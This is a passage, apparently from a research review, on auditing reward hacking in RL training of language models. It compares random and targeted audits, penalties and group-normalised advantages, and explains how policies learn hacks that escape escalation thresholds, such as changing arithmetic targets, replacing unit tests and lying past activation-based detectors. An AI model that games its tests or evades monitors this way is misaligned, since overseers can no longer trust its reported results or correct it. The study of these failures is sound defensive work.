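In Countdown-Code, the arithmetic environment by Khalifa and colleagues, an honest answer for the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and the target 26 is 3 × 7 + 5. The common hack in Li and colleagues' runs is to write an expression such as 3 × 5 + 7 and change the target to 22. Khalifa and colleagues had found that the same 3-billion-parameter model, trained without worked examples, changed the target in every hack. The expensive evaluation compares the expression with the original numbers and target.

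| | LeetCode | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
| Trained parameters | A small set of added weights (LoRA) | All |
| Prompts × outputs per step | 16 × 16 | 32 × 8 |
| Reward for passing / failing / malformed output | 3.5 / 0.5 / 0 | 1.2 / 0.2 / 0 |
| Hacks at the start | 24.2% | 25.4% |
| Usual share of passing outputs audited | 33% | 28% |
| Reflected penalty | −2.5 | −0.8 |
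| Main held-out test | 119 problems, 32 samples each | 1,000 problems, 8 samples each |

Every run lasts 40 steps and starts from a checkpoint of an earlier run without audits. "Late hacking" means the average hacking rate over the last ten steps. Without audits, late hacking in LeetCode was 53.4%, and 98% of outputs defined their own tests.

### Correcting advantages instead of rewards

Because the division distorts corrected rewards, one remedy is to apply the correction after it. Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman analysed this approach for coding agents in *Audit the group, not the patch*, a blog post of October 2026. Li and colleagues describe the method and test it in training:

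1. Compute the group's normalised advantages from the cheap check. Call one of them A_cheap.
2. Decide by lottery, with probability q, whether to audit the group. An audit covers every passing output in it.
3. For an audited group, compute the normalised advantages again from the corrected rewards. Call the new value A_full.
4. Use A_cheap for groups without an audit, and A_cheap + (A_full − A_cheap)/q for audited groups.

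The corrected advantage averages A_full because the lottery now only multiplies a difference that the code has already normalised. In the group of four hacks and four failures, A_cheap for a hack is +0.94 and A_full is −0.94. With q = 0.28, a hack receives +0.94 in 72% of cases and −5.75 in the rest, for an average of −0.94. The corrected advantages can exceed the usual limit of 2.47 because nothing divides them again. Li and colleagues had to switch off the training program's own normalisation because it would have brought the bias back.

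Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman measured the variance of various random corrections, both for single attempts and for whole groups. They used fixed records of agents working on software tasks and did not train a policy. To reduce the variance, they direct more audits to groups with many passing outputs, whereas Li and colleagues' targeted design starts with the groups that have the fewest. The two designs have different aims, and an audit that makes the estimate more precise is not necessarily the one that most discourages hacking.

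### What unbiased corrections cost in training

Both unbiased corrections reduced hacking. In Countdown-Code, when single outputs were weighted by inverse probability, without the division, late hacking was below 1% in all three seeds (repetitions with different random numbers). When whole groups' advantages were corrected instead, it was between 0.35% and 2.19%. But policies trained with either correction solved fewer held-out problems than those trained with the targeted design, which uses the reflected penalty without reweighting it.

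| Design in Countdown-Code | Points below the targeted design, by seed | Audits in training |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting single outputs | 6.1, 11.8, 7.3 | 1,225–1,355 |
| Correcting group advantages, uniform lottery | 8.0, 11.5, 10.0 | 1,429 (first seed) |
| Correcting group advantages, more audits where few outputs pass | 1.2 (one seed) | 1,498 |
| Full audit | −2.1, 0.0, 2.2 | 4,931–5,089 |

The targeted design used about 1,400 audits, 28% as many as the full audit. Its lead over weighted single outputs is significant at the 5% level on held-out problems (p = 0.040, from a t-test on the three seeds) but not for correctness late in training (p = 0.055). For the uniform group correction, the 95% interval excludes zero in every seed, but these intervals measure variation between problems, not between training runs.

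Part of the gap comes from answers that hit the length limit. Under weighting, 3.3–13.9% of held-out answers did, compared with at most 1.6% under the targeted design. A longer limit would have corrected few of them. When Li and colleagues let 1,779 cut-off answers continue to twice the limit, only nine became correct. Among answers that the grader could read, the targeted design still led by 4.5–5.9 points.

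The full audit is the most informative comparison because the uniform group correction has the same expected gradient on a given batch. If following that gradient were harmful, the full audit would have done badly too, but it stayed within about two points of the targeted design. Changing which groups were more likely to be audited then recovered most of the loss without changing the expected gradient. Li and colleagues conclude that the loss comes from the randomness of the estimate and the allocation of audits, but they haven't identified which part of the randomness causes it. The reallocation also had an advantage, because they tuned it on 1,000 groups with 5,250 extra labels that don't count towards its 1,498 audits.

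Two single-seed runs tested weaker versions of the correction. Adding the division to the weighted rewards left late hacking at 19.1% instead of 0.8%, which is consistent with the near-zero push in the worked example. The other run kept the weighting without the division but aimed to give hacks the same reward as failures, the exact analogue of the unbiased true reward. Late hacking was 14.7%, and that target doesn't discourage hacks on problems the policy can't solve. An accurate reward can therefore be less useful in training than one that deliberately scores hacks below failures.

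The projected correction of Moya and colleagues, which had worked on digit substitution, did worse. When Li and colleagues trained all parameters, the original version collapsed the policy within one step. Li and colleagues then adapted the projection to the optimiser's rescaling, but late hacking still rose to 64.8%, compared with 15.2% without the projection. These results come from single runs, and the original guarantee doesn't apply to the adapted method.

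The LeetCode runs don't show this drawback. Late hacking under the group correction was 0.12%, 3.44% and 0.16%, and held-out accuracy didn't detectably differ from the targeted design's in any seed. However, accuracy barely moved even when hacking was widespread, so this comparison couldn't have revealed much.

### Paying for rare audits with larger penalties

Becker's case for rare, heavy punishment depends only on the expected penalty. In the running example, hold p(1 − c) at 0.7. A hack then earns 0.3 on average and an honest attempt 0.4, so with centred advantages the expected update reduces hacking at every p. The variance of a hack's reward is

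p(1 − p)(1 − c)² = 0.49 × (1 − p)/p

To see the effect of this variance, suppose the developer wants to estimate the average reward of hacks with a standard error of 0.05, half the gap in average reward between hacks and honest attempts.

| p | c | Variance of a hack's reward | Hacks needed | Audits falling on those hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 84 | 59 |
| 0.1 | −6 | 4.41 | 1,764 | 176 |
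| 0.01 | −69 | 48.5 | 19,404 | 194 |

Lowering the audit probability p saves no audits if precision must stay the same, because the number of hacks needed rises enough to offset the lower audit rate. The number of audits that fall on hacks is 196 × (1 − p), which rises as p falls. Training can tolerate noisier updates than this, so some of Becker's saving may remain at moderate penalties. But at c = −69, one caught hack in a group of eight lowers the group's mean by 8.75 and raises the advantage of the other seven outputs by the same amount, including failures and any unaudited hacks. These errors cancel over many steps, but a large one may change the policy before they do.

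Noisy rewards are not always harmful. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), corrupting up to 20% of the rewards lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's score on programming problems by less than one percentage point, and corrupting 30% lowered it by about two, although the confidence intervals allow larger drops. However, rewards between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, and the heavier penalties in the table produce variances many times larger.

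Li and colleagues tried one heavy penalty under scarce audits. In LeetCode, with their targeted design and the usual reflected penalty of −2.5, auditing 20% of passing outputs suppressed hacking in two seeds. Auditing 10% did not, and late hacking reached 40.2% and 45.0%. They then ran the 10% budget with a penalty of −11.5, in one seed and with group normalisation. This penalty is c = −4 when rewards are rescaled so that passing earns 1 and failing earns 0. The expected penalty per passing hack was roughly 0.5, compared with roughly 0.4 in the successful runs at 20%. If only the product of audit rate and penalty size mattered, the heavy penalty should have worked at least as well.

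Hacking at first fell to 2.0% around steps 16–20, but rose to 10.2% in steps 36–40. When the researchers continued the run with a fresh optimiser, hacking reached 44.9% within ten steps.

Noise could explain the relapse, but the division by the standard deviation is the likelier cause. Suppose all of a group's passing outputs are hacks and an audit covers the whole group. Any penalty below the reward for failure then exactly reverses the normalised advantages, so −11.5 has the same effect as −2.5. In line with this, a penalty of only −0.25 also suppressed hacking at the 33% budget, in one seed. Stronger evidence comes from another test at the 10% budget, in which Li and colleagues multiplied the audited groups' change in advantage by 3.1 after the division. Late hacking was 0.04%, with 456 audits over the run. The group correction, which multiplies that change by ten at this budget, left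 0.82%. Both results come from single seeds, but they suggest that a harsher penalty can make up for less frequent audits if the added severity is applied after normalisation.

Random audits with the heavy penalty also suggest this. At an audit probability of 40%, the expected penalty is 2, which exceeds the largest possible gain from hacking. With centred advantages, auditing single outputs or whole groups would have the same average effect. With the division, whole-group audits in both seeds failed to suppress hacking, as Gupta's rule would predict for a hack that wins 60% of the time. Auditing single outputs left 39 and 32 percentage points less late hacking, although in one seed hacking still rose to 13.7%.

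Normalisation thus works like the Caltech economists' cap on fines. It limits the advantage and so sets a minimum audit probability, such as 25% for separate audits in the group of four hacks and four failures. But a developer can remove the limit on the advantage by changing the code, whereas a tax authority can't collect money that the taxpayer doesn't have.

Rare, heavy penalties are more effective against taxpayers because taxpayers are risk-averse, but they are less reliable for training a policy because of noise in the updates. The developer can reduce this noise with larger batches or smaller steps, but that requires more computation and, for a given precision, at least as many audits. Adding more groups to the batch does not change the bias from group normalisation.

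## Predictable escalation and reward hacking

Random audits use much of their budget on outputs that turn out to be fine. A developer with some hint about which outputs are hacks will want to use it to escalate suspicious cases, for example by sending code to an expert when a judge gives it a high suspicion score, when the judge's confidence is low, or when the code defines its own test function. At first, escalation usually finds more errors per review than random auditing. But it is a cutoff rule, so outputs that don't cross the threshold get no audit. If the policy can produce hacks that the rule doesn't flag, training makes those hacks more frequent, and the audits don't reveal the increase.

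### How training finds the gap

We can split the hacks in the running example into two kinds. Flagged hacks show the feature that triggers escalation, so they always get an audit and earn −1. Unflagged hacks don't show it and always earn 1. Honest attempts still average 0.4.

Suppose the policy starts with 90% honest attempts, 9% flagged hacks and 1% unflagged hacks. Mean reward is 0.28, so honest attempts have an average advantage of +0.12, flagged hacks −1.28 and unflagged hacks +0.72. The update therefore favours unflagged hacks most, even though the policy has no information about the rule and does no planning.

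We can follow this over several updates by having each update multiply the probability of each kind by e raised to its average reward, then rescale the three probabilities to sum to one. This is the natural policy gradient, a standard variant with simple arithmetic. Relative to honest attempts, unflagged hacks then become 1.8 times as likely with each update, while flagged hacks become a quarter as likely.

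| Updates | Honest attempts | Flagged hacks | Unflagged hacks | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 36.0% |
| 1 | 95.7% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 38.3% |
| 2 | 95.9% | 0.6% | 3.5% | 38.4% |
| 4 | 89.1% | 0.03% | 10.9% | 35.6% |
| 6 | 71.1% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.4% |
| 8 | 42.6% | 0.0% | 57.4% | 17.0% |
| 10 | 18.2% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 7.3% |

The rule appears to work for two updates. Hacking falls from 10% to 4.1% and the policy solves more tasks than before, so a developer who stopped the test there would adopt the rule.

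Without any audits, hacks of both kinds together would have reached 82% after about six updates instead of ten. A rule that initially caught nine hacks out of ten therefore delayed them by about four updates. Catching 99 out of 100 would have delayed them by about eight. The delay grows only logarithmically as the detector's miss rate falls, because the missed hacks multiply.

The example simplifies in two ways. Ordinary gradient steps on three separate parameters give the same result more slowly, and unflagged hacks at first lose ground to honest attempts, which gain most from the fall in flagged hacks because they are common. More importantly, the example treats the two kinds of hack as unrelated. In a neural network, penalising flagged hacks may also make unflagged ones rarer, if the model produces both in similar ways. The policy might then stop sampling unflagged hacks altogether. If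 it doesn't, this effect fades, because audits have little left to penalise once flagged hacks are rare.

### What limits the damage

In the tax example, the authority lost only $300,000 out of a possible $1.5 million when taxpayers bunched at the cutoff. The loss was limited because the authority had set the cutoff on the quantity it wanted to collect, so taxpayers had to pay a substantial amount to escape an audit.

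A suspicion score has no such link to what the developer wants. An unflagged hack is worthless to the developer whether its score is just under the threshold or far below it. A closer tax analogy would be an authority that audits untidy returns and so receives tidy returns that report no income.

A developer should not expect outputs to cluster just below the audit threshold. Taxpayers cluster at the cutoff because it is the lowest income they can report without being audited. Unflagged hacks all earn the same reward, so training raises the probability of each by the same factor and leaves them spread out below the threshold. They would cluster just below it only if more suspicious hacks also passed the cheap check more often. The absence of a cluster is therefore not evidence that the audit rule is working.

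Something else has to limit the damage in training. The policy's repertoire may contain no unflagged hacks, or progress on the task may limit their spread. If honest attempts succeeded 80% of the time from the start, unflagged hacks would reach only 7.6% after ten updates.

A KL penalty for drifting from the starting policy also helps. If β is the penalty's weight relative to reward, the best policy multiplies each starting probability by e^(average reward/β). Training then settles at the values the table gives for 1/β updates, which is 3.5% unflagged hacks with β = 0.5 and 82% with β = 0.1. The penalty also limits how much honest performance can improve.

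Finally, a hack may need some real work to succeed. The forum post *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes an experiment with a simplified version of the word game Codenames. A language model gives a clue, and a fixed guesser picks words in order of similarity to the clue until it hits a bad word. The true score is the number of good words guessed. One simulated overseer stopped after checking two of the four bad words, which left a permanent gap in its coverage.

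A model trained with a full check reached a true score of 3.29. With the incomplete check, the overseer's score rose to 4.22, but the true score was 2.78. The loss stayed moderate, probably because a clue still had to fit the good words and avoid the two bad words that the overseer checked. When the researchers added a reward for fooling the overseer, the true score fell to 1.73, while the overseer's score was still 4.00. So the incomplete check allowed much more damage than ordinary training caused in that run. A hack like overwriting a test file requires no work on the task, so nothing comparable limits the damage it can do.

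### What escalated cases can't reveal

Under an escalation rule, cases below the threshold have zero probability of being audited. No weighting can correct for that, so any estimate relies on the cheap check's results for those cases.

In the example, 46% of outputs pass at the start. Subtracting the flagged hacks gives an estimated success rate of 37%, close to the true 36%. After ten updates, 89% of outputs pass and the audits find no hacks to subtract, so the estimate is 89%, while the true rate is 7%. The procedure has not changed, but its error has grown from one percentage point to 82 because training shifted the outputs toward hacks that the procedure misses.

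Retraining the check on the audit results doesn't solve this. A developer might use the expert verdicts to train a reward model, which is a second network that predicts how good an output is. If all its labels come from escalated outputs, they are equally consistent with every unflagged pass being correct and with most of them being hacks. Adding more labels from escalated outputs can't show which is true. The reward model may still judge unflagged outputs correctly if unflagged hacks resemble flagged ones, but the data can't confirm that it does.

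Retraining can even make the problem worse. Suppose the rule also flags 5% of correct outputs. At the start, 83% of the passing outputs it escalates are hacks, but after four updates only 2% are, and the rest are false alarms. A reward model retrained on recent cases would learn that the suspicious feature is harmless. A developer who relaxed the rule as a result would start rewarding hacks with that feature again.

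Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, studied a related loop where labels are not limited to escalated cases. In iterative RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers alternate between training the policy against a reward model and retraining the reward model on preferences about the policy's newest outputs. Gauthier and colleagues found that the policy can still drift towards outputs that the reward model overrates, and that retraining on these outputs can reinforce the errors. In their small simulations, this was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted, and a larger reward model helped considerably.

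In Gauthier and colleagues' model, a policy that anticipated the next round of retraining would avoid overrated outputs, because the labels would soon correct their ratings, whereas a taxpayer who anticipates the authority's next move is harder to police. Ordinary training ignores the effect of retraining, so they add it as a term in the reward. One version estimates the correction from how the reward model's scores change between retraining rounds. With a one-billion-parameter model, it won 54.6% of non-tied comparisons with standard training, and a version with access to the true preferences won 63.2%. Both depend on labels for the overrated outputs. If only escalated outputs had labels, retraining would correct the scores of unflagged hacks only by accident, so there would be little correction for the added term to capture.

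An audit rule can also do badly even when it excludes nothing. In *The Delegation Blind Spot*, Gupta (2026) mainly asks whether the choices that AI agents make for customers reveal what those customers value, but also simulates several ways to choose audits in an appendix. Each audit reveals the true outcome of one of 4,000 synthetic records, and inverse-probability weighting combines the results with predictions that don't require an audit. In one scenario, the quantity being estimated shifts from 0.0065 to −0.104 while everything visible in the records stays the same. The table gives the results of 1,000 repetitions with an expected 100 audits each.

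| How the simulation chose audits | Typical error | Share of nominal 95% intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| More often where past predictions were wrong | 0.0663 | 88.9% |
| Uniformly at random | 0.0577 | 93.9% |
| By a rule designed to withstand shifts | 0.0558 | 93.4% |

Uniform sampling would have matched the past-error rule with about 76 audits, judging by the usual relation between sample size and error. The weighting keeps the estimates right on average, so the difference comes from noise, which arose because the past-error rule rarely sampled the cases where the new errors occurred. Gupta constructed the shift to be severe and trained no policy, so the result illustrates a risk without measuring how often it occurs. Reward hacking would tend to produce shifts of this kind, since training increases whichever errors the audits miss.

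### How high a minimum audit probability must be

The obvious remedy is to give every passing output a minimum probability of being audited, whatever its suspicion score. A low minimum is enough to reveal unflagged hacks, but discouraging them takes a much higher one.

Becker's condition applies to each kind of hack separately, so the minimum audit rate must satisfy it for unflagged hacks. In the running example, that rate must be more than 60% with c = 0 or 30% with the reflected penalty, the same as for purely random audits. Escalation doesn't lower these rates, because the audits it adds all fall on flagged hacks.

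The next table repeats the ten updates with different minimums and the reflected penalty. The last column gives the average number of unflagged hacks that the random audits would catch in a batch of 256 outputs after the tenth update.

| Minimum audit probability | Average reward of an unflagged hack | Unflagged hacks after ten updates | Catches in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 81.8% | 0 |
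| 1% | 0.98 | 78.6% | 2.0 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 62.3% | 8.0 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 7.6% | 3.9 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 1.1% | 0.8 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.2% | 0.2 |

A minimum audit rate of 1% barely slows the hacking, but it lets the developer detect it. With batches of 256, the expected number of catches reaches one after about five updates, when 17% of outputs are unflagged hacks. Real updates are usually much smaller, so more batches can be sampled before hacking spreads. If each update were a tenth as large, the first catch would come when about 3% of outputs were unflagged hacks. A low minimum protects the policy only if the developer responds to a catch, for example by stopping the run, repairing the cheap check or raising the audit rate.

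The required minimum is highest on problems that the policy never solves. On these problems, it is 50% with the reflected penalty, and c = 0 never works. *Steering RL Training*, a forum post about the LeetCode environment, describes a run that failed in this way. Hacks caught by a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy lost the reward for passing. When hacks made up about 20% of outputs, a hack earned 0.8 on average and an ordinary failure 0.5, so training still favoured hacks over failures. According to the post, a larger penalty would have lowered the average for hacks to a calculated −0.1, but it would also have punished correct outputs more severely when the monitor wrongly flagged them.

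A developer could keep the minimum low and punish hacks caught by the lottery more heavily than those caught by escalation, but noise and group normalisation limit the effect of such rare, heavy penalties.

Escalation on top of a sufficient minimum also requires more audits. Of 1,000 outputs at the start of the example, 460 pass, of which 90 are flagged hacks. Auditing all 90 and 30% of the remaining 370 takes 201 audits. Auditing 30% of all passing outputs takes 138, and any rate above 30% discourages both kinds of hack. The 63 additional audits make flagged hacks disappear sooner, which may be worthwhile if those hacks do serious harm, but they don't replace any of the random audits, and could only do so if the penalty on flagged hacks carried over to unflagged ones.

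### Tests in training

Few experiments test threshold exploitation directly. The closest is in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025). In it, low-cost labellers prefer a lie to the truth if they don't notice the lie, while high-cost labellers recognise lies. A lie detector based on a language model's internal activations determines which responses go to the high-cost labellers. The experiment uses simulated labels, in which an undetected lie is worth 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1.

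If lies were caught at random with probability d, a lie would be worth 2 − 3d on average, and the truth would be worth more whenever d was above one third. Cundy and Gleave could vary the share of lies their detector caught from about 35% to 99.8% by moving its threshold. Random detection at these rates would always have favoured the truth, though only barely at the lowest rate. Yet in some settings, policies trained with GRPO evaded the detector and lied in more than 85% of their answers. A detector's catch rate on a fixed dataset is therefore a poor predictor of its catch rate on the lies that a policy learns to tell.

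The conditions that produced honest policies also fit the mechanism. GRPO produced them when the detector caught a high enough share of lies or when the KL penalty was strong enough. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), lying stayed below 25% at realistic catch rates. DPO learns from fixed pairs of responses, so the policy generates nothing during training and has little chance to discover lies that the detector misses.

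Cundy and Gleave's experiment still only partly matches escalation in training. They used the detector only to label a dataset, from which a reward model learned to score the policy's answers. The policy could therefore have been exploiting the reward model's mistakes as well as the detector's. Their models had at most eight billion parameters and had already been trained to be honest, and every question had a truthful answer available in the prompt.

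Li and colleagues observed something similar with a selection rule instead of a detector. The rule audited groups with few passes, and hacks that received only the reward for failure spread beyond those groups. The Codenames experiment also has a fixed region without checks, but that region is part of every output, and the policy can't avoid scrutiny by switching to a different kind of clue.

The evidence on training against monitors is mixed. In *Steering RL Training*, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over runs in which the model learned to hack, though there were too few runs to attribute this to evasion. Imperfect monitors still prevented hacking in many runs, including all three that used a penalty triggered by a thresholded monitor with about 80% accuracy.

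That last result counts against treating threshold exploitation as inevitable. The three-kind example assumes that unflagged hacks exist from the start, that the policy samples them, and that penalties on flagged hacks don't affect them. The runs began with a model that almost never hacked, so the monitor could penalise the behaviour when it first appeared. They also lasted only 200 steps, which may have been too few for a small policy to find a way around the monitor.

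### The case for escalation

The main argument for escalation is that it uses scarce reviews well. At the start of the running example, with 5% false alarms, a review has an 83% chance of finding a hack in an escalated output, compared with 22% in a randomly chosen passing output. If the policy never changed, escalation would clearly be the better use of the budget for finding errors. Cundy and Gleave calculate that their scheme needs fewer high-cost labels than random allocation to obtain an honest policy when the model doesn't adapt to the detector.

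Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, found an advantage in training too. Their reward model compares two responses and estimates how far the pair lies from its training data. If this uncertainty exceeds a threshold, a slower language model that reasons before answering judges the pair instead. On the hardest part of one benchmark, a leading reward model chose the better response 46.6% of the time, which is worse than chance, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 chose it 78.9% of the time.

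The reward model made more mistakes on the pairs it was less certain about, so sending those to the judge improved accuracy more than sending the same number of pairs chosen at random. The policies trained with this routing were also better. This is good evidence that uncertainty helps allocate reviews during training, even though the policy changes throughout.

The work by Xu and colleagues is weaker evidence about exploitation. They compare routing rules by benchmark accuracy and by the quality of the resulting policies, and a rule can do better on both even if some errors move to pairs on which the reward model is confidently wrong. Routing by uncertainty offers some protection, because a new kind of hack may look unfamiliar and trigger a review. But reward models are known to favour certain styles, and a response that wins through a familiar style could leave the uncertainty low.

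Escalation and random audits can also support each other. When a random audit catches a hack that the escalation rule missed, the developer can extend the rule to cover it. In the three-kind example, each extension that cuts the share of unflagged hacks tenfold gives the developer about four more updates. Random audits have to continue after every extension, because the next hack to spread will be one that the new rule doesn't flag.

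## Random and targeted audits compared in training

Li and colleagues compared random and predictable audits in training and found that a predictable rule worked better. In LeetCode, hacking spread under random audits, while the targeted design whose accuracy served as the benchmark earlier nearly eliminated it with about half as many audits. This design sorts the groups in each batch by how many of their outputs pass the cheap check, then audits whole groups, fewest passes first, until it has covered a fixed share of the batch's passing outputs. If the next group doesn't fit the remaining budget, a lottery determines whether it is audited.

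This low-pass rule is close to a cutoff rule, so its success is surprising. The way group-relative advantages depend on the number of passes partly explains it.

### Why a hack gains most where few outputs pass

Take a group of K outputs of which k pass, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. The mean reward is k/K, so a pass lies 1 − k/K above it. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives each pass an advantage of

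A = √( (K − 1)(K − k) / (K k) )

In a group of 16 outputs, a passing output has an advantage of 2.56 if one other output passes (k = 2) and 0.56 if eleven others do (k = 12). An uncaught hack receives the same advantage as a correct answer, so its advantage is largest when few outputs pass.

Suppose now that every pass in a group is a hack. The group's push on hacks is the sum of their advantages divided by the group size, or k × A/K. Auditing the whole group with the reflected penalty reverses this push, so each audit lowers it by 2A/K.

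| Hacks in a group of 16 | Advantage of each | Push on hacks | Audits needed | Reduction per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.56 | 0.32 | 2 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 0.42 | 4 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 8 | 0.12 |
| 12 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 12 | 0.07 |
| 14 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 14 | 0.05 |

Two hacks in a group change the policy as much as fourteen do, but reversing the change takes two audits instead of fourteen. Each pass has a smaller advantage when more of the group passes. Dividing by the standard deviation isn't the main reason, because even without it the advantage of a pass is 1 − k/K, where k is the number of passes in a group of K.

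A batch with one group from each row of the table would have 40 passing outputs, all of them hacks, and a total push of +1.96. With 14 audits, the low-pass rule covers the first three groups and changes the total to −0.48, which discourages hacking. A lottery with the same penalty that audits each group with a probability of 35% also needs 14 audits on average, but it leaves an average push of +0.59, which still encourages hacking.

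Li and colleagues prove that the low-pass rule makes the expected push on hacks as low as the budget permits, under four conditions:

- The alternatives also audit whole groups, and they choose groups only by pass count or by lot.
- Every caught hack receives the same reward.
- A group's mix of hacks and correct answers depends on nothing but its pass count and chance.
- The reduction per audit never increases with the pass count.

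In the proof, each audit brings a known reduction that depends on the group, so the best plan starts with the group where the reduction per audit is largest. The last condition can fail if low-pass groups contain mostly correct answers and high-pass groups mostly hacks. To see how much this matters, Li and colleagues tested the rule on 72 snapshots of about 1,000 prompts each, scoring every snapshot in two ways. The rule was exactly optimal in 123 of the 144 cases and very close to optimal in the others.

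The rule resembles Border and Sobel's schemes, in which audits become rarer as reported income rises. But tax theory also accounts for how taxpayers respond to the audit rule, whereas Li and colleagues' theorem covers one update from a fixed policy. The effect of many updates can only be found by training.

### The LeetCode comparison

Li and colleagues compared the low-pass rule with two random designs, using the usual starting checkpoint, reflected penalty and 33% budget. One design audited whole groups in random order, and the other audited individual outputs chosen at random. The researchers fixed the main measure and the decision rule before each comparison.

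| Audit rule | Late hacking, by seed | Hacking on held-out problems, by seed | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest passes first | 0.08%, 0.00%, 0.16% | 0.3%, 0.1%, 0.1% | 1,314–1,385 |
| Whole groups in random order | 36.3%, 51.7%, 45.0% | 50.8%, 62.2%, 49.1% | 2,451–2,714 |
| Single outputs by lot | 45.6%, 49.9%, 55.8% | – | About 2,650 on average |
| No audits | 53.4% (one seed) | – | 0 |

The low-pass rule eliminated hacking within about ten steps. The number of audits also fell, because it is set as a share of passing outputs and fewer outputs pass once hacks disappear. Under the random designs, hacking spread and the number of audits rose with it.

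The low-pass rule did better partly because it found more hacks. In the first five steps, while the policies were still similar, 55–63% of its audits caught a hack, against 44–46% of audits that took the groups in random order. This is about 1.3 times as many hacks per audit, a modest gain compared with the difference in outcomes. The hacks it caught were also the ones that training was reinforcing most strongly.

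Random selection also failed in Countdown-Code, although Li and colleagues ran that comparison with only one seed. Random whole-group auditing used 69% more audits than the low-pass rule but left late hacking at 50.1%, compared with 0.08% under that rule. The resulting policy's solve rate on held-out problems was also 5.3 percentage points lower.

### Why these random audits failed

Becker's condition helps explain the result. On problems that the policy never solves, the reflected penalty needs an audit probability above 50% to deter hacking. At 33%, a hack on these problems earns an average reward of 0.34, while an honest failure earns nothing. Random audits at that rate can discourage hacks on problems the policy often solves, but they still encourage them on the hardest ones. Most of the hacks were on hard problems. On held-out problems, the starting policy hacked in 7.7% of its answers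 to the hardest third and in none of its answers to the easiest third.

The low-pass rule audits many of the hard problems with near certainty and skips most of the easy ones. It therefore satisfies Becker's condition where that condition is hardest to meet, but leaves hacks that gain little unchecked.

So the random designs failed because their expected penalty was too small, which scaling can correct. The group correction described earlier fixes this, since its average push equals that of a full audit. In the five-group batch, that average is −1.96 at any audit probability. In LeetCode, the correction kept late hacking below 4% with 1,394–1,470 audits, only slightly more than the low-pass rule used. The random audits of Moya and colleagues also worked, with a correction whose strength didn't depend on the audit probability.

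The experiments compare two ways to make a small number of audits effective. A developer can concentrate them where hacks gain most, or spread them at random and enlarge each correction. Enlarging the corrections made training noisier, and accuracy was also lower in Countdown-Code.

The reallocated group correction, which recovered most of the lost accuracy, combines random and targeted audits. Its audit probabilities fell as the pass count rose, with a minimum of 10%, and late hacking was 0.27%. This schedule resembles Border and Sobel's more closely than the low-pass rule does, and it leaves no region unobserved because every group with a passing output can be audited. The design is only promising so far, because it was run with one seed.

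### What a caught hack should earn

The low-pass rule depends on the reflected penalty. In a group with four hacks and twelve failures, each hack has an advantage of +1.68 without an audit, and each failure has −0.56. If an audit catches the hacks and gives them the reward for failure, all sixteen rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so the group neither reinforces nor discourages hacking. The reflected penalty exactly reverses the original advantages, giving each hack −1.68 and each failure +0.56.

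Li and colleagues tested both corrections in LeetCode. For the partial audits, they covered eight groups per step.

| Outputs that get an audit | Reward for a caught hack | Late hacking | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight random groups | Same as failure | 42.5% | 4,069 |
| Eight groups with the fewest passes | Same as failure | 46.4% | 3,348 |
| Eight groups with the fewest passes | Reflected penalty | 0.04% | 1,779 |
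| All that pass | Same as failure | 3.1% | 5,161 |

Each row is a single run. With the milder correction, targeted audits did no better than random ones. Auditing low-pass groups with the reflected penalty did better than auditing every passing output with the milder correction, and took about a third as many audits.

In three later runs with full audits, the milder correction left late hacking at 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4%, while the reflected penalty eliminated it each time. The milder correction also did less to reduce test replacement, a habit that correct outputs can sustain. In the worst of the three runs, 43% of late outputs replaced the tests, compared with at most 0.12% in any run with the reflected penalty.

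Cancelling the reward can be enough if hacking is still rare. In *Steering RL Training*, the policy almost never hacked at the start, and a perfect monitor that took away the reward for passing kept hacking near zero for 200 steps. When the same monitor only removed hacks from the update, hacking rose slightly, to 0.9%. If a group has a lone hack among honest passes, cancelling its reward gives it the same reward as a failure, which is below the group average and so discourages hacking. Cancelling no longer has this effect in groups where only hacks pass.

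### Whether hacks evaded the rule

In the LeetCode runs with the milder correction, hacks also shifted to groups the rule was unlikely to select. At first, about half of them were in groups with at least 12 passes out of 16. That share rose to over 80% as hacking spread, and the eight groups with the fewest passes no longer contained more hacks than eight random groups.

A simpler explanation for this pattern than exploitation of a threshold is that hacks pass the check run on every output, so more hacking means higher pass counts. Late in the run that audited the eight groups with the lowest pass counts, 86% of outputs passed, an average of 13.8 in each group of 16. At that rate, most hacks would be in high-pass groups under any audit rule. Hacking also reached almost the same level under random selection, which has no gap to exploit. The correction was probably too weak from the start,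 and the shift in pass counts then removed whatever benefit targeting might have had.

The runs with the reflected penalty show that audits can sharply reduce hacking despite a gap in coverage. These runs started from the same checkpoint, so about half of their hacks were also in groups that the rule reached last, if at all. Hacking collapsed in those groups too. The penalties seem to have carried over from one kind of problem to another, and the held-out results support this. On the easiest third of problems, the starting policy solved every problem every time but replaced the tests in 15.1% of its answers. After training with the low-pass rule, the rate was 0.02%. Any audit would have confirmed these answers as correct, so the decline almost certainly came from penalties on harder problems. When whole groups were audited in random order, the rate rose to 98.6%.

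In the three-kind example of escalation, flagged and unflagged hacks are unrelated by assumption, so this carry-over cannot occur. Here they are the same trick on different problems, which favours the low-pass rule. A policy that used one trick on hard problems and another on easy ones might behave more like the example.

### Whether training can move the pass count

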